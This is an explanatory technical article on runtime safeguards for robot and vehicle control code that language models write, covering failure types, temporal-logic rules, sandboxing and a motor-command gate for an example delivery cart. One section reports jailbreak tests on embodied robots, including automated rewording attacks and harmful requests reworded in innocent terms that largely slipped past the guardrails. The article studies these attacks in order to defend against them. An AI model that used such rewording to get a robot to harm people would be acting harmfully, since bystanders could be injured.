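# Runtime safety mechanisms for robot and vehicle control code written by language models

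## How language models write control code, and how that code fails

Control code is software that moves a robot or a vehicle. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand, but since 2022 language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have written it too. A person types or speaks a request, and the model returns a program that moves a robot arm, a delivery robot, a drone or a car. Runtime safety mechanisms are the parts of the machine that limit what such a program can do while it runs. They restrict which functions and motors it can use, check its commands, and switch to a simpler controller when the program should no longer be in control.

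Runtime safety mechanisms matter because good evidence about whether control code works is hard to get. A repair to ordinary software often comes with tests that anyone can rerun in seconds. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of models that program physical machines, that robot code comes without such tests. Somebody has to run it on a robot or in a simulator, which takes time and money, and the result can still be wrong. A program may therefore reach the machine with little evidence that it works, so the safety mechanisms have to work even if the program is bad.

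### A delivery cart and some basic terms

One example is an indoor cart that carries parcels along a corridor to a dock. Its speed limit is 2.0 m/s, and it brakes at 2.0 m/s². It responds 0.2 s after a command, so at full speed it travels 0.4 m before responding. Its safeguards check it every 0.05 s, in which time it travels at most 0.1 m. It must stay at least 0.5 m from people.

The controller, here a program written by a language model, decides the cart's speed and direction. It runs in a control loop, repeatedly reading the sensors, computing a command and sending it to the actuators, which are the motors and brakes that turn commands into motion. An exception is the signal a program raises when it cannot carry out an operation, such as a division by zero. The program then stops unless other code handles the exception. A timeout is a fixed limit on how long the system waits for an answer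 or a command. If nothing arrives in that time, the system does something else, such as braking.

### Where the model sits

The oldest arrangement has the model write a program once, before the task begins. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a model a few requests with matching Python code, then gave it a new request as a comment and let it continue. The code could call primitives, ready-made functions that find an object in the camera image or set the robot's speed. A program in that style looks like this:

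```python
# go left until the mug is in view, then say so
while not detect_object("mug"):            # primitive: search the camera image
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=-0.1, z=0)   # primitive: 0.1 m/s to the left
robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0, z=0)          # stop
robot.say("I can see the mug.")
```

The first line is the human's request, and the model writes the rest, including the speed, which nobody specified. The model has finished by the time the robot moves, so the loop checks the camera without it. If there is no mug, the robot keeps going left until something else stops it. The fourth line of code, the command after the loop, also matters. A similar loop in the 2022 paper has no command after it, so whether the robot halts depends on what the speed primitive does with the last value it received. The researchers screened each program before running it, refusing imports and a few risky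 Python features, but this did not restrict where the robot went.

Other systems use the model to write new code during the task. In VLCP, which Li and colleagues describe, a model writes a short control function, then looks at the scene again at intervals and rewrites the function. Over 57 simulated tasks this succeeded 35.1% of the time, against 3.5% when the same system called the model once per run. The function received fresh sensor readings in both conditions, so the gain came from revising the code and from the extra model calls this required. Those calls are slow. CaP-X, another system that writes robot programs, took a median of 845 seconds per run on one set of simulated manipulation tasks. A simulator can pause for that long and a tabletop arm can often hold still, but a drone has to keep flying while it waits for new code.

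The third possibility is to rewrite the program between attempts and then freeze it. By 2026 this was mostly done by coding agents, which are language models inside software that lets them open files, run programs, read the results and edit again. In ACE-CaP-0, one of the systems in the survey, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms, and people helped reset the scene at most ten times per task. The frozen programs then succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, without help from a human or the agent. Practice on the real arm was essential for plugging in a charger. A program developed only in simulation failed in every real trial, while one developed on the arm, with simulation available on demand, succeeded in all of them.

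Progress is uneven. In PyRUA-REAL, a study on a two-arm station, the agent first succeeded at storing blocks after about 1.5 hours and at a pushing task after about 45 hours. After 240 hours, it had no frozen program that could plug in an Ethernet cable. ASPIRE works mainly in simulation, where it records images before and after each primitive call, repairs the program and saves the lesson for later tasks. It has also transferred the resulting skills to real robots. Agent as Policy keeps the coding agent running while a real arm works, and reports success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight configurations.

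These arrangements differ more in safety than in their success rates. A frozen program doesn't change, so an engineer can read, test and approve that exact version. An agent that stays online may send the arm code written less than a minute earlier, so any check before execution has to be automatic and quick. Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so dropping a charger counts the same as driving it into the table.

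### Driving code and driving commands

Research on cars developed similarly, but more cautiously at first. *LaMPilot*, by Ma, Cui and colleagues, treated driving as a code-writing task. The model could call a set of driving functions, and the researchers built safety criteria into those functions. In the benchmark's simulator, the model received an instruction and a description of the traffic in words, and returned a program.

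In *LLM4AD*, a review from the same group (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the best performer was GPT-4 with corrections from human evaluators, which completed 92.7% of the test tasks and collided in 0.9%. A licensed driver using a keyboard completed 98.0% without a collision. Two conventional rule-based drivers never collided either, but they ignored the instructions and completed at most 20.4%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The review concluded that models of that generation should not directly control safety-critical functions, and that a separate, fast control system should have final authority.

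Talk2Drive followed that division of labour on a real car. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, connected GPT-4, running in the cloud, to a vehicle that already had its own driving software. When a passenger said something like "I am really in a hurry now", the model wrote a short command script that changed a few settings, including the target speed and how far ahead on the planned path the car aims when it steers. The existing software then did the driving. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* states that the language models only assisted it.

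Talk2Drive checked each script before executing it. The car ignored any script with an invalid format, and the system refused to execute a script if a value was unsafe for the situation, such as a target speed above the legal limit. The team reports that Talk2Drive cut the rate at which human drivers took over by 75.9%. This rate measures trust and comfort. A driver may be content with a setting that is slightly too fast and not take over, and the figure does not show how the checks would handle a bad value within the permitted range.

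By September 2026, researchers had removed most of the layer between the model and the actuators. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones in a parking lot, with a safety driver ready to brake. The models had three tools: one returned camera images and the car's state, one set steering and speed for a chosen duration, and one stopped the car. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way, and xAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not get past the first corner. Li and colleagues would not count these single commands as a program, because they leave nothing to store and inspect. But the actuators still receive a speed and a steering angle, so the problem is the same for a safeguard close to the actuators.

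Delay caused some of the problems. The car kept moving while a model planned, so the model could act on an image of a place the car had already left. In one development run with an earlier interface, the car travelled 2.4 m while a model planned a single manoeuvre. The final interface stamps every response with the time and the age of the image, and the car brakes when a command expires, after 5 to 60 seconds. This timeout works well if a model stops responding, but it protects much less against a wrong command. At the maximum permitted speed of 3.5 m/s, the car covers 17.5 m in the shortest allowed duration of 5 seconds, unless the model or the safety driver intervenes first.

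### Three classes of failure

The cart makes the failures easier to separate. Suppose it has wheels that let it slide sideways as well as roll forward, and a model has written this program:

```python
# follow the middle of the corridor to the dock
while distance_to("dock") > 2.0:
    offset = offset_from_centre()      # metres, positive = left of centre
    cart.set_velocity(forward=1.5, left=-0.5 * offset)
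    wait(0.05)
cart.dock()                            # primitive: slow down and park
```

Some code cannot run at all. If the model forgets a bracket, Python rejects the file before running any of it, so the cart doesn't move and the only harm is a late parcel. But correct syntax is weak evidence that the code will work. Li and colleagues cite ViLaIn, a system that writes formal planning problems for robots. At least 99% of its output had correct syntax, but in its hardest domain only 58% led to a plan that a validator accepted.

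Other code fails while running. The camera may return no image, so the offset has no value and the multiplication raises an exception. The program may also hang while waiting for a reading that never comes. A call to a primitive that does not exist also fails at this stage unless someone checks for it beforehand, because Python looks up the function only when it reaches that line. By then the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s, and if its motors hold the last speed they received, it continues down the corridor without steering.

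The remaining class is code that runs but does the wrong thing. If the minus sign in front of 0.5 is missing, the program is still valid Python, but a cart slightly left of centre steers further left. With the correct sign the offset shrinks as e^(−0.5t), where t is the time in seconds, and with the reversed sign it grows as e^(0.5t). Ignoring the response delay, a cart that starts 2 cm off centre is less than a millimetre off after 6.4 seconds with the correct sign. With the wrong sign it is about half a metre off and heading towards the wall and anyone walking there. Its total speed is then 1.52 m/s, well below the ceiling. This is a silent logic error: the sensors work, the loop runs on time and no exception occurs. A careless test can also miss it, because in a noise-free simulator a cart that starts exactly on the centre line has an offset of zero and drives straight with either sign.

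The review of driving models describes a program that a model wrote in the driving benchmark. A car stands still 6.8 m ahead, and the passenger tells the vehicle to start. The program stops for a stationary car closer than 5 m, but this one is farther away, so the vehicle accelerates towards the speed limit and could hit it. The review attributes the failure to the model's slowness, which prevents it from reasoning afresh at every moment. That is fair, but the program is also at fault because it checks the distance only once. A loop could have repeated the check without another call to the model.

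The table shows which failures each kind of safeguard can detect.

| Safeguard | Code that cannot run | Code that fails while running | Code that runs and does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of syntax and function names before the run | Yes | Some cases, such as a missing function | No |
| Sandbox: limits the files, functions and actuators the program can reach | No | No | Only an attempt to go outside the limits |
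| Formal verification: a proof that the program meets a written specification | Yes | Errors that the proof covers | Behaviour that the specification forbids |
| Runtime monitor or safety filter: checks behaviour or commands; a filter can also change or block a command | No | Only through the motion that follows | Yes, if a command or the motion breaks a stated limit |
| Timeout or error-triggered safe mode: reacts to errors, crashes and missing commands | Yes | Yes | No |
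| Fallback controller: a simpler controller that takes over | Depends on the test that triggers the handover | Depends on the same test | Depends on the same test |

For the cart with the reversed sign, the entry in the last column depends on which limits someone specified. A monitor that checks only the 2.0 m/s speed limit will pass every command as the cart heads for the wall. If it also checks the 0.5 m minimum distance to people, it will react when a person is in the way. Catching the same mistake in an empty corridor requires a limit on the distance from the centre line or from the wall.

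## Stating what the robot or vehicle must never do

A specification describes required or forbidden behaviour precisely enough for a machine to check. A limit on the cart's distance from the centre line is one example. "Drive carefully" is not a specification, because no sensor can measure how careful the driving is.

### From a hazard to a limit

The machinery standard ISO 12100 distinguishes between a hazard (a potential source of harm), a hazardous situation (one in which a person is exposed to the hazard), and the harm itself. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction. For the cart, the hazard is a moving vehicle, the hazardous situation is a person too close to its path, and the harm is an injury. A useful rule forbids the hazardous situation, because a rule against injuries is broken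 only after someone has been hurt.

To write the rule, an engineer names the harm, picks a quantity that changes before the harm occurs, and sets a limit on that quantity. The engineer also states which sensor measures it and the sensor's maximum error, because the error tightens the limit. If the cart's front scanner can read 0.05 m too far, a measured gap of 0.50 m may be only 0.45 m, so the safeguard must keep the reading at 0.55 m or more to maintain a true gap of 0.50 m. In the table, the 0.5 m limit comes from the cart's description, and the other values are assumptions for the example.

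| Harm | Measured quantity | True limit | Sensor and its largest error | Limit on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cart hits a person | Gap to the nearest person | At least 0.5 m while the cart moves | Front laser scanner, 0.05 m | At least 0.55 m |
| The cart hits the wall or pins someone against it | Distance from the centre line | At most 0.30 m | Side scanners, 0.03 m | At most 0.27 m |
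| The cart falls down the stairs | Distance to the top step | At least 1.0 m | Position on a stored map, 0.10 m | At least 1.10 m |

The second rule catches the reversed sign. A cart that starts 2 cm off centre is 0.27 m off after about 5.2 seconds, more than a second before it reaches half a metre. The side scanners should measure this distance separately from the function that the control code uses to steer, because a fault in a shared function can give both the control code and the safeguard the wrong distance.

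An error margin protects a person whose distance the scanner slightly overestimates, but not one the scanner misses, perhaps because an open door hides them.

### How far away the cart must start to stop

To stay at least 0.5 m from a stationary person, the cart must start stopping when the person is 2.0 m away. Up to 0.05 s can pass before the next check, and the cart then needs 0.2 s to respond, so it may continue at full speed for 0.25 s and travel 0.25 s × 2.0 m/s = 0.5 m. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 2.0²/(2 × 2.0) = 1.0 m. The cart therefore needs 1.5 m to stop, and adding the 0.5 m limit gives 2.0 m.

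A person walking towards the cart uses up part of the gap. The stop takes 0.25 s plus 2.0/2.0 = 1.0 s of braking, or 1.25 s in all. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in that time, so the cart must start stopping at 4.0 m, or at a reading of 4.05 m with the scanner's error included. For any speed *v* in metres per second, the required true distance in metres is:

```text
D(v) = 0.5 + 0.25v + v²/4 + 1.6 × (0.25 + v/2)
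```

The first term is the gap that must remain, the next two are the cart's travel, and the last is the person's travel. At 1.0 m/s the result is 2.2 m, so the cart should not approach a blind corner faster than 1.0 m/s if a person could first appear at a reading of 2.25 m.

The required distance depends heavily on braking. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves the deceleration to 1.0 m/s², the cart needs 6.6 m for the same approaching person. The engineer should measure the cart's braking in the worst conditions it may meet in service and use that value.

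The rule also needs the words "while the cart moves". Without them, the safeguard would report a violation when a person walks up to a stopped cart, even though the cart did not cause this and could not prevent it.

### Two languages for rules

Temporal logics are formal languages for rules about how events unfold over time. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, treats a run as a sequence of steps, and at each step a basic statement such as "the dock is clear" is either true or false. Besides the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies", LTL has operators for time. G means that something holds at every step, F that it holds at some step now or later, X that it holds at the next step, and U that one thing holds until another does. A rule that the cart may enter the dock only when nobody is there looks like this:

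```text
G( enter(dock) -> clear(dock) )
```

"Never" is G with a "not" inside it, so `G(!enter(stairwell))` keeps the cart out of the stairwell for the whole run.

LTL can express order, but its steps have no fixed length and its statements have no degrees. Signal temporal logic, or STL, works with measured values and clock times, as *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) explains in applying it to robots. The cart's distance rule for one stop lasting 1.25 s becomes:

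```text
G[0, 1.25]( gap >= 0.5 )
```

An STL rule also has a robustness value, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule or how badly the run broke it. For a single comparison such as "gap ≥ 0.5", the value is the gap minus 0.5. For "always", it is the smallest value in the time window, because a single violation breaks the rule. For "eventually", it is the largest, because the condition has to hold only once.

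Suppose the cart is travelling at 2.0 m/s and a stationary person is 2.10 m ahead when the need to stop arises. The gap then changes as follows:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 2.10 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Gap minus 0.5 (m) | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The robustness is 0.10 m, the smallest number in the last row. If the person had been 1.90 m away, every gap would be 0.20 m shorter and the robustness would be −0.10 m, which is a violation. This number is more useful than a yes or no because it can be compared with the measurement error. If these are scanner readings with an error of up to 0.05 m, a robustness of 0.10 m still shows that the cart kept its distance at those moments, but 0.03 m would not be enough to show this.

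Before the cart moves, an engineer can try to prove that a program obeys the formula, and a monitor can evaluate the same formula while the cart is moving.

### RoboGuard: a second model derives the rules

People can write such formulas directly, or write restricted English that software converts into logic. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), software can also learn the formulas from examples of good and bad behaviour. All three methods are easier when the engineer knows the site in advance. A robot that enters unfamiliar buildings needs rules about rooms and objects that nobody has listed.

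RoboGuard leaves that part to a language model. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for robots whose plans come from another language model. Before deployment, the designer supplies a list of the functions the robot can call and a few rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

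During operation, a mapping system maintains a graph of the places the robot can reach and the objects near them. The second model, called the root of trust, receives the graph and the rules. It does not receive the user's request, so a malicious user cannot influence it through the prompt. It works through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and produces LTL constraints that name actual places, such as `G(!goto(region_1))`. RoboGuard then joins the constraints with "and".

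The next stage uses conventional software, not a language model. The software converts the combined formula into an automaton, a set of states with a transition for each possible action, and follows the proposed plan through it. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies the safety constraints. The paper describes this as following the original plan as far as the rules allow, but the published algorithm is cruder and returns either the whole plan or the safety specification alone.

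The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and entering a forbidden zone, and worded each in ten ways. Running these 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated environment gave 210 trials per attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both the planner and the root of trust.

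Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all prompts that openly asked for harm. RoboPAIR, an automated attack in which one model keeps rewording a request until another complies, raised the share of unsafe plans to 92.3%. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's internal constraints. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks in the comparison. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on.

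One of the real trials shows why it helps to derive rules during operation. The user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard produced a constraint that kept the robot from driving to the person's location.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies its constraints. The remaining failures therefore came from constraints that the model omitted or got wrong. In some trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Removing the model's written reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in the office-building environments.

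Even perfect RoboGuard constraints would not protect the cart from its reversed sign, because they govern calls such as "go to this region" and contain no distances or speeds. The researchers acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, and say their design could use another logic instead.

### How well the result carries over

Other teams have since obtained much weaker results with RoboGuard. Li and colleagues cite a test on RoboJailBench in which RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81.11% to 31.11%. When the attack described the harmful action in innocent words, 94.44% of attempts still succeeded.

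In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails on 300 harmful household instructions under five attacks, again with GPT-4o as the planner. Averaged over the attacks, the simulated harm occurred in 47.7% of episodes without a guardrail and in 23.9% with RoboGuard. By their count, RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of the episodes. That seems too few to explain a drop of nearly 24 percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules.

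RoboGuard did worst in tests by Obi and colleagues, where it authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands and, in simulation, 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. They were comparing it with their own system, SafeGate, on a benchmark they had built. Their larger test also judged commands before a plan existed, while RoboGuard mainly checks plans. Still, some of the simulated tasks exposed a real weakness. A request to bring someone a bottle breaks no explicit rule, but it may be dangerous if nobody knows what the bottle contains.

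These tests differ in their hazards, attacks and planners, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The original 2.3% is good evidence that RoboGuard can keep a mobile robot away from places its rules cover, but poor evidence of how well it prevents fires, poisoning or electric shocks in a kitchen, which Wang and colleagues included. Most of these results also depend on GPT-4o, and a newer model might derive better rules.

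### Rules that are well formed and wrong

Like control code, a temporal-logic formula can have correct syntax and still not mean what the engineer intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that leading models write formulas with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but often get the meaning wrong.

The clearest figures are for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions had valid syntax, but only 24.8% matched the intended problem. The best model with additional training for the task reached 34.2%. The descriptions covered tasks, not safety rules for robots, so these figures are not error rates for a system like RoboGuard.

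The cart's dock rule shows how such an error can look. Someone asks for a rule that the cart must not enter the dock until it is clear, and a model writes:

```text
(!enter(dock)) U clear(dock)
```

This is valid LTL and closely resembles the English sentence, but it stops restricting the cart once the dock has been clear for a single step. If a worker walks in after that, the formula still allows the cart to enter. The earlier version with G requires the dock to be clear whenever the cart enters.

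RoboGuard's own instructions have a similar problem. Their suggested pattern for rules against blocking a place is `G(goto(a) -> F(!goto(a)))`, apparently meant to make the robot leave again. However, the basic statements in RoboGuard's formulas are actions. A plan that drives to an emergency exit and then answers a question satisfies the literal formula, because answering is not a "go to" action, but the robot is still in front of the exit. Even a formula about the robot's position would allow it to wait there for an hour, since LTL does not measure elapsed time.

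An error like this can be worse than having no formula, because the check then reports a dangerous plan as safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that if the planner also uses the formula to choose its actions, it will optimise for the wrong task.

Restricting what the model can write helps prevent syntax errors. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) replaces free text generation with questions that have predefined answers, and builds the LTL formula from the answers. A wrong answer can still produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning. In *T3 Planner* (2025), a model drafts STL formulas, and people trained in formal methods check their syntax and meaning.

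These reviewers should also test the formula on short example runs. In one run, a worker should walk in after the dock was clear, and in another, the cart should wait outside a dock that never clears. The version with U gets both wrong, because it accepts an entry in the first and rejects the harmless wait in the second. Reviewers must also confirm that each name in the formula refers to the right object, since a correct rule about "dock" won't protect the dock if the map attaches that name to the room next door.

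### What engineers should fix in advance

Fixed rules avoid the risk of a new translation error in each scene. Wang and colleagues' comparison included AgentSpec, which checks each action against explicit rules without consulting a model. It wrongly blocked 3.4% of safe tasks and added almost no delay. The robot completed 63.8% of the safe tasks, against 64.8% without a guardrail. But AgentSpec reduced harm only to 35.6%, a smaller reduction than RoboGuard's. Fixed rules cover the hazards that somebody anticipated, and household instructions can be dangerous in many other ways.

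Letting a model write more of the rules can instead make the system block safe tasks. RoboSafe, which checks every action against conditions written by a model, cut harm to 5.8% in the same comparison but blocked 91% of the safe tasks. RoboGuard's model calls added 7.6 seconds per episode. At full speed, the cart travels about 15 m in that time, so a model cannot derive a rule in time to make the cart brake for a person ahead.

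In SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards in a command, and the system matches them to templates that people wrote in advance. Each template contains conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before a particular action, and conditions that stop the robot at once. Fixed logic then authorises the command, rejects it or requests more information. In Obi and colleagues' benchmark, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The same team wrote the first templates and the benchmark, so SafeGate could well do worse in an independent test. If no template fits a hazard, SafeGate prompts the user to create one, which leaves a safety decision to someone who may have no training for it and wants the task done.

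For the cart, the engineer should write the rules on distance, speed and forbidden areas, and the control code should have no way to change them. Li and colleagues also consider small, stable requirements such as geofences and speed limits easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction. A model can still help by detecting hazards, such as a wet-floor sign or a ladder across the corridor. It is safest to let the model lower the speed limit or close off an area, but never relax a limit the engineer set. The engineer's limits then still apply if the model misses a hazard, though a mistaken restriction may delay a parcel.

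## Restricting what the code can reach and command

The engineer's limits hold only if the control code cannot change or bypass them. Restrictions at three levels help prevent this. The programming language can limit which functions the code can call, the operating system can limit which files, memory and networks it can use, and the machine's command path can limit the commands that reach the motors.

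### Inside the programming language

Liang and colleagues screened each program's text and limited the names it could use. The screening rejected imports, names beginning with two underscores, which Python reserves for its own use, and calls to `exec` and `eval`, which run text as code. Their system then passed the program to Python with two dictionaries. One held every function the program might need, such as those for detecting objects and moving the arm. The other started empty and collected the variables and functions the program created.

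The program cannot call a function by name if the engineer leaves it out of the first dictionary. For the cart, the engineer would include `set_velocity` and omit any function that changes the speed limit. Calling a function that does not exist normally causes an error, but the 2022 system could instead ask the model to write the missing function, then check the new function for missing names and repeat the process. If a cart program called `back_away_quickly`, the model would write that function. Because an invented function still has to move the cart through the supplied primitives, the limits belong on those primitives.

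Restrictions inside the language catch mistakes, but they are not a security boundary, because the program runs in the same process as the code that restricts it. They also do not limit processor time or memory, so an endless loop can block everything else in that process, including a safeguard.

### Processes and containers

Running the control code in a separate process solves part of this problem. The operating system gives each process its own memory, and the engineer can run the code under a user account that has no access to the motors or to other programs' files. The control code then sends its requests as messages to another process. A container adds a private view of the file system and network, and caps on processor and memory use, but it still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages the hardware.

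Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested a container on a small quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap four-core computer. They put a full-featured flight controller inside the container and kept a simpler one outside. The container had one core to itself, could not raise its own priority, and had no internet connection or direct access to the sensors or motors. Software outside the container sent it copies of the sensor readings and could use or ignore the motor values it returned 400 times a second.

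The container used almost no extra processor time. The four cores were idle 95 to 99% of the time with or without it. With a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, they were idle only 77 to 86% of the time. But that virtual machine imitated an older processor in software, so the figure is a poor guide to current virtual machines, which use the processor's built-in support. Idle time also does not measure delay, since a core that is idle 99% of the time can still deliver a command too late.

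The researchers then tried to overload the drone from inside the container. One program read or wrote memory as fast as it could. Although the program stayed on its own core, the drone drifted and soon crashed because all four cores share the same connection to memory. When the researchers capped each core's memory traffic, the drone wobbled and then steadied. In another test, a program flooded the channel for motor values. The drone flew in widening circles until a monitor detected that its orientation was too far off, closed the channel and switched to the simpler controller.

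These tests show that limiting processor cores is not enough to protect a controller on the same computer. They are only demonstrations, though, because the paper plots individual flights and gives no success rates. Chen and colleagues also excluded bugs and logic errors from the threats they considered. The reversed sign in the cart's code doesn't make it use more memory or send more messages, so none of these caps would affect it.

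### Stronger isolation and its cost

A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its container. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. A small virtual machine, such as those that Amazon's Firecracker runs, has its own complete kernel. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that limits a program to its own block of memory and the functions that the surrounding software supplies.

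| Method | What it separates | What the program still shares | Cost to a control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Memory, and files and devices that its account cannot open | Kernel, processor time, network | Passing messages between processes |
| Container | Also its view of files, processes and the network | Kernel, and the connection to memory | Little more than a separate process |
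| gVisor | Most requests that would otherwise go to the host's kernel | Part of the host's kernel, and the hardware | Slower file and network operations; calculations run at nearly full speed |
| Small virtual machine | The whole kernel | Hardware, and the software that runs the virtual machine | Memory for a second kernel, start-up time, and delays when the host is busy |
| WebAssembly | Memory, and every function the host does not supply | The process that hosts it | Slower calculations, especially for Python, which needs an interpreter inside the sandbox |

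Whether a control loop can tolerate these delays depends on its deadline. The drone's controller sends motor values every 2.5 ms, so an extra delay of 5 ms would make it miss two updates. The cart's code sends a speed every 50 ms. At 2.0 m/s, the cart travels 1 cm during the same 5 ms delay and 40 cm during a rare pause of 200 ms. The engineer should therefore measure the longest delay on the cart's own computer under heavy load, since such pauses may not show up in an average.

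A delay inside the sandbox makes the steering worse, but it does not lengthen the emergency stop if the safeguards run outside the sandbox and it cannot take the processor time or memory they need. For code that may be wrong but is not hostile, a container with its own core and a cap on memory traffic is a reasonable choice for the cart. A small virtual machine is safer if the code might be hostile, for example because the agent that wrote it also reads text from strangers.

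### Controlling access to the motors

All these methods treat a motor command as an ordinary message. A program in a flawless sandbox can still drive the cart into a wall if the sandbox lets it send speed commands. The cart therefore needs a gate, a small program outside the sandbox that checks each request against the permission scope. The permission scope is the explicit list of calls, value ranges and durations that the control code may use.

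The list has to cover more than speeds. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a Talk2Drive script engages the car's driving software and changes the driving settings by publishing messages on ROS topics. ROS is a widely used framework for robot software, and topics are the named channels over which its programs exchange messages. The car used the original ROS, which does not control who may publish on a topic, so Talk2Drive's own checks had to keep scripts from publishing on other topics. Talk2Drive also checked whether a request made sense at that moment, and refused to move left when the car was already in the leftmost lane.

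ROS 2, its successor, has access control that the engineer has to turn on. Each program gets a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may read or publish on, and the communication software blocks access to all others. Encrypting and authenticating the messages adds some delay. The access control does not check the values inside a message, so a program that may publish on the speed topic can publish any speed. On the cart, the control code should publish only on a request topic, which the gate reads, and only the gate should have permission to publish on the topic that the motor controller reads.

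The gate's range checks should specify which values to accept rather than which to reject. A faulty calculation can produce NaN ("not a number"), and any size comparison with NaN is false. The test "reject if the speed is above 1.5" therefore lets NaN through, while "accept only if the speed is between 0 and 1.5" blocks it.

Motion commands should also expire, and how soon depends on how quickly the sender can renew them. In DrivingBench, the median time between a model's previous tool call and its next motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1, so very short commands would have stopped the car repeatedly. Even though commands could last up to 60 seconds, the car was moving for only 15% of one of Fable's attempts. A program in a loop can renew its commands much faster. The cart's code sends a speed every 0.05 seconds, so each command can expire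 after 0.15 seconds. If the code stops sending, the cart travels about 0.23 m at 1.5 m/s before the gate sends a brake command.

Limiting the requested speed does not necessarily limit the actual speed. In DrivingBench, GPT-5.6 Sol requested 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s. Ramabadran and colleagues traced such overshoots to the car's control software. While the car stood still, the software kept raising its acceleration command, and once the car moved, the accumulated command carried it past the requested speed. Neither of the system's speed limits applied, because it rejected only requests above 3.5 m/s and disengaged only if the measured speed stayed above 6 m/s for half a second.

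The cart needs a tighter limit on measured speed. If the gate allows requests up to 1.5 m/s, it could brake whenever the measured speed exceeds 1.7 m/s. If the motors can accelerate the cart at no more than 1.0 m/s², the cart could gain at most 0.25 m/s in the 0.25 s before the brakes act. It would then reach at most 1.95 m/s, still below the 2.0 m/s used to calculate the stopping distance.

The control code may request a stop, but it must not be able to block, delay or cancel one. The cart's emergency button should cut the motor power directly and let springs close the brakes, without involving software. When a safeguard orders a stop, the cart should stay still until a person clears the stop. DrivingBench was more lenient with the model's own stop tool, since a new motion command could start the car again. Its independent means of stopping was a safety driver, who ended all ten failed attempts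 by braking.

### The cart's permission scope

In the table below, "brake" means the cart slows down until a valid command arrives, and "stop" means it stays still until a person clears the stop. The numbers are assumed for the example.

| Item | What the control code may do | Response to anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Run the approved version for one trip of up to 120 s | Stop |
| Computer | Use one core, 256 MB of memory and a capped share of memory traffic, with no access to other files, devices or the internet | The operating system refuses or slows the program |
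| Topics | Publish on the request topic and read the gate's replies | ROS 2 blocks the message |
| All calls together | Make up to 80 requests per second | Stop |
| `distance_to(place)` | Ask only about "dock" | Return an error and brake |
| `offset_from_centre()` | Call it without arguments | Return an error and brake |
| `set_velocity(forward, left)` | Request 0 to 1.5 m/s forward and −0.2 to 0.2 m/s to the left | Reject and brake |
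| Change of speed | Every 0.05 s, raise the forward speed by up to 0.05 m/s and change the sideways speed by up to 0.02 m/s; reduce the forward speed at any time | Reduce the change to the permitted amount |
| Duration | Keep a speed for 0.15 s without renewing it | Brake |
| Measured speed | Move at up to 1.7 m/s | Stop |
| `wait(seconds)` | Wait for 0.05 to 0.10 s | Return an error and brake |
| `dock()` | Call it once per trip, within 2.2 m of the dock | Reject and brake |
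| `stop()` | Call it at any time | None needed |
| Any other call, such as changing a limit, clearing a stop or editing the map | Nothing | Stop |

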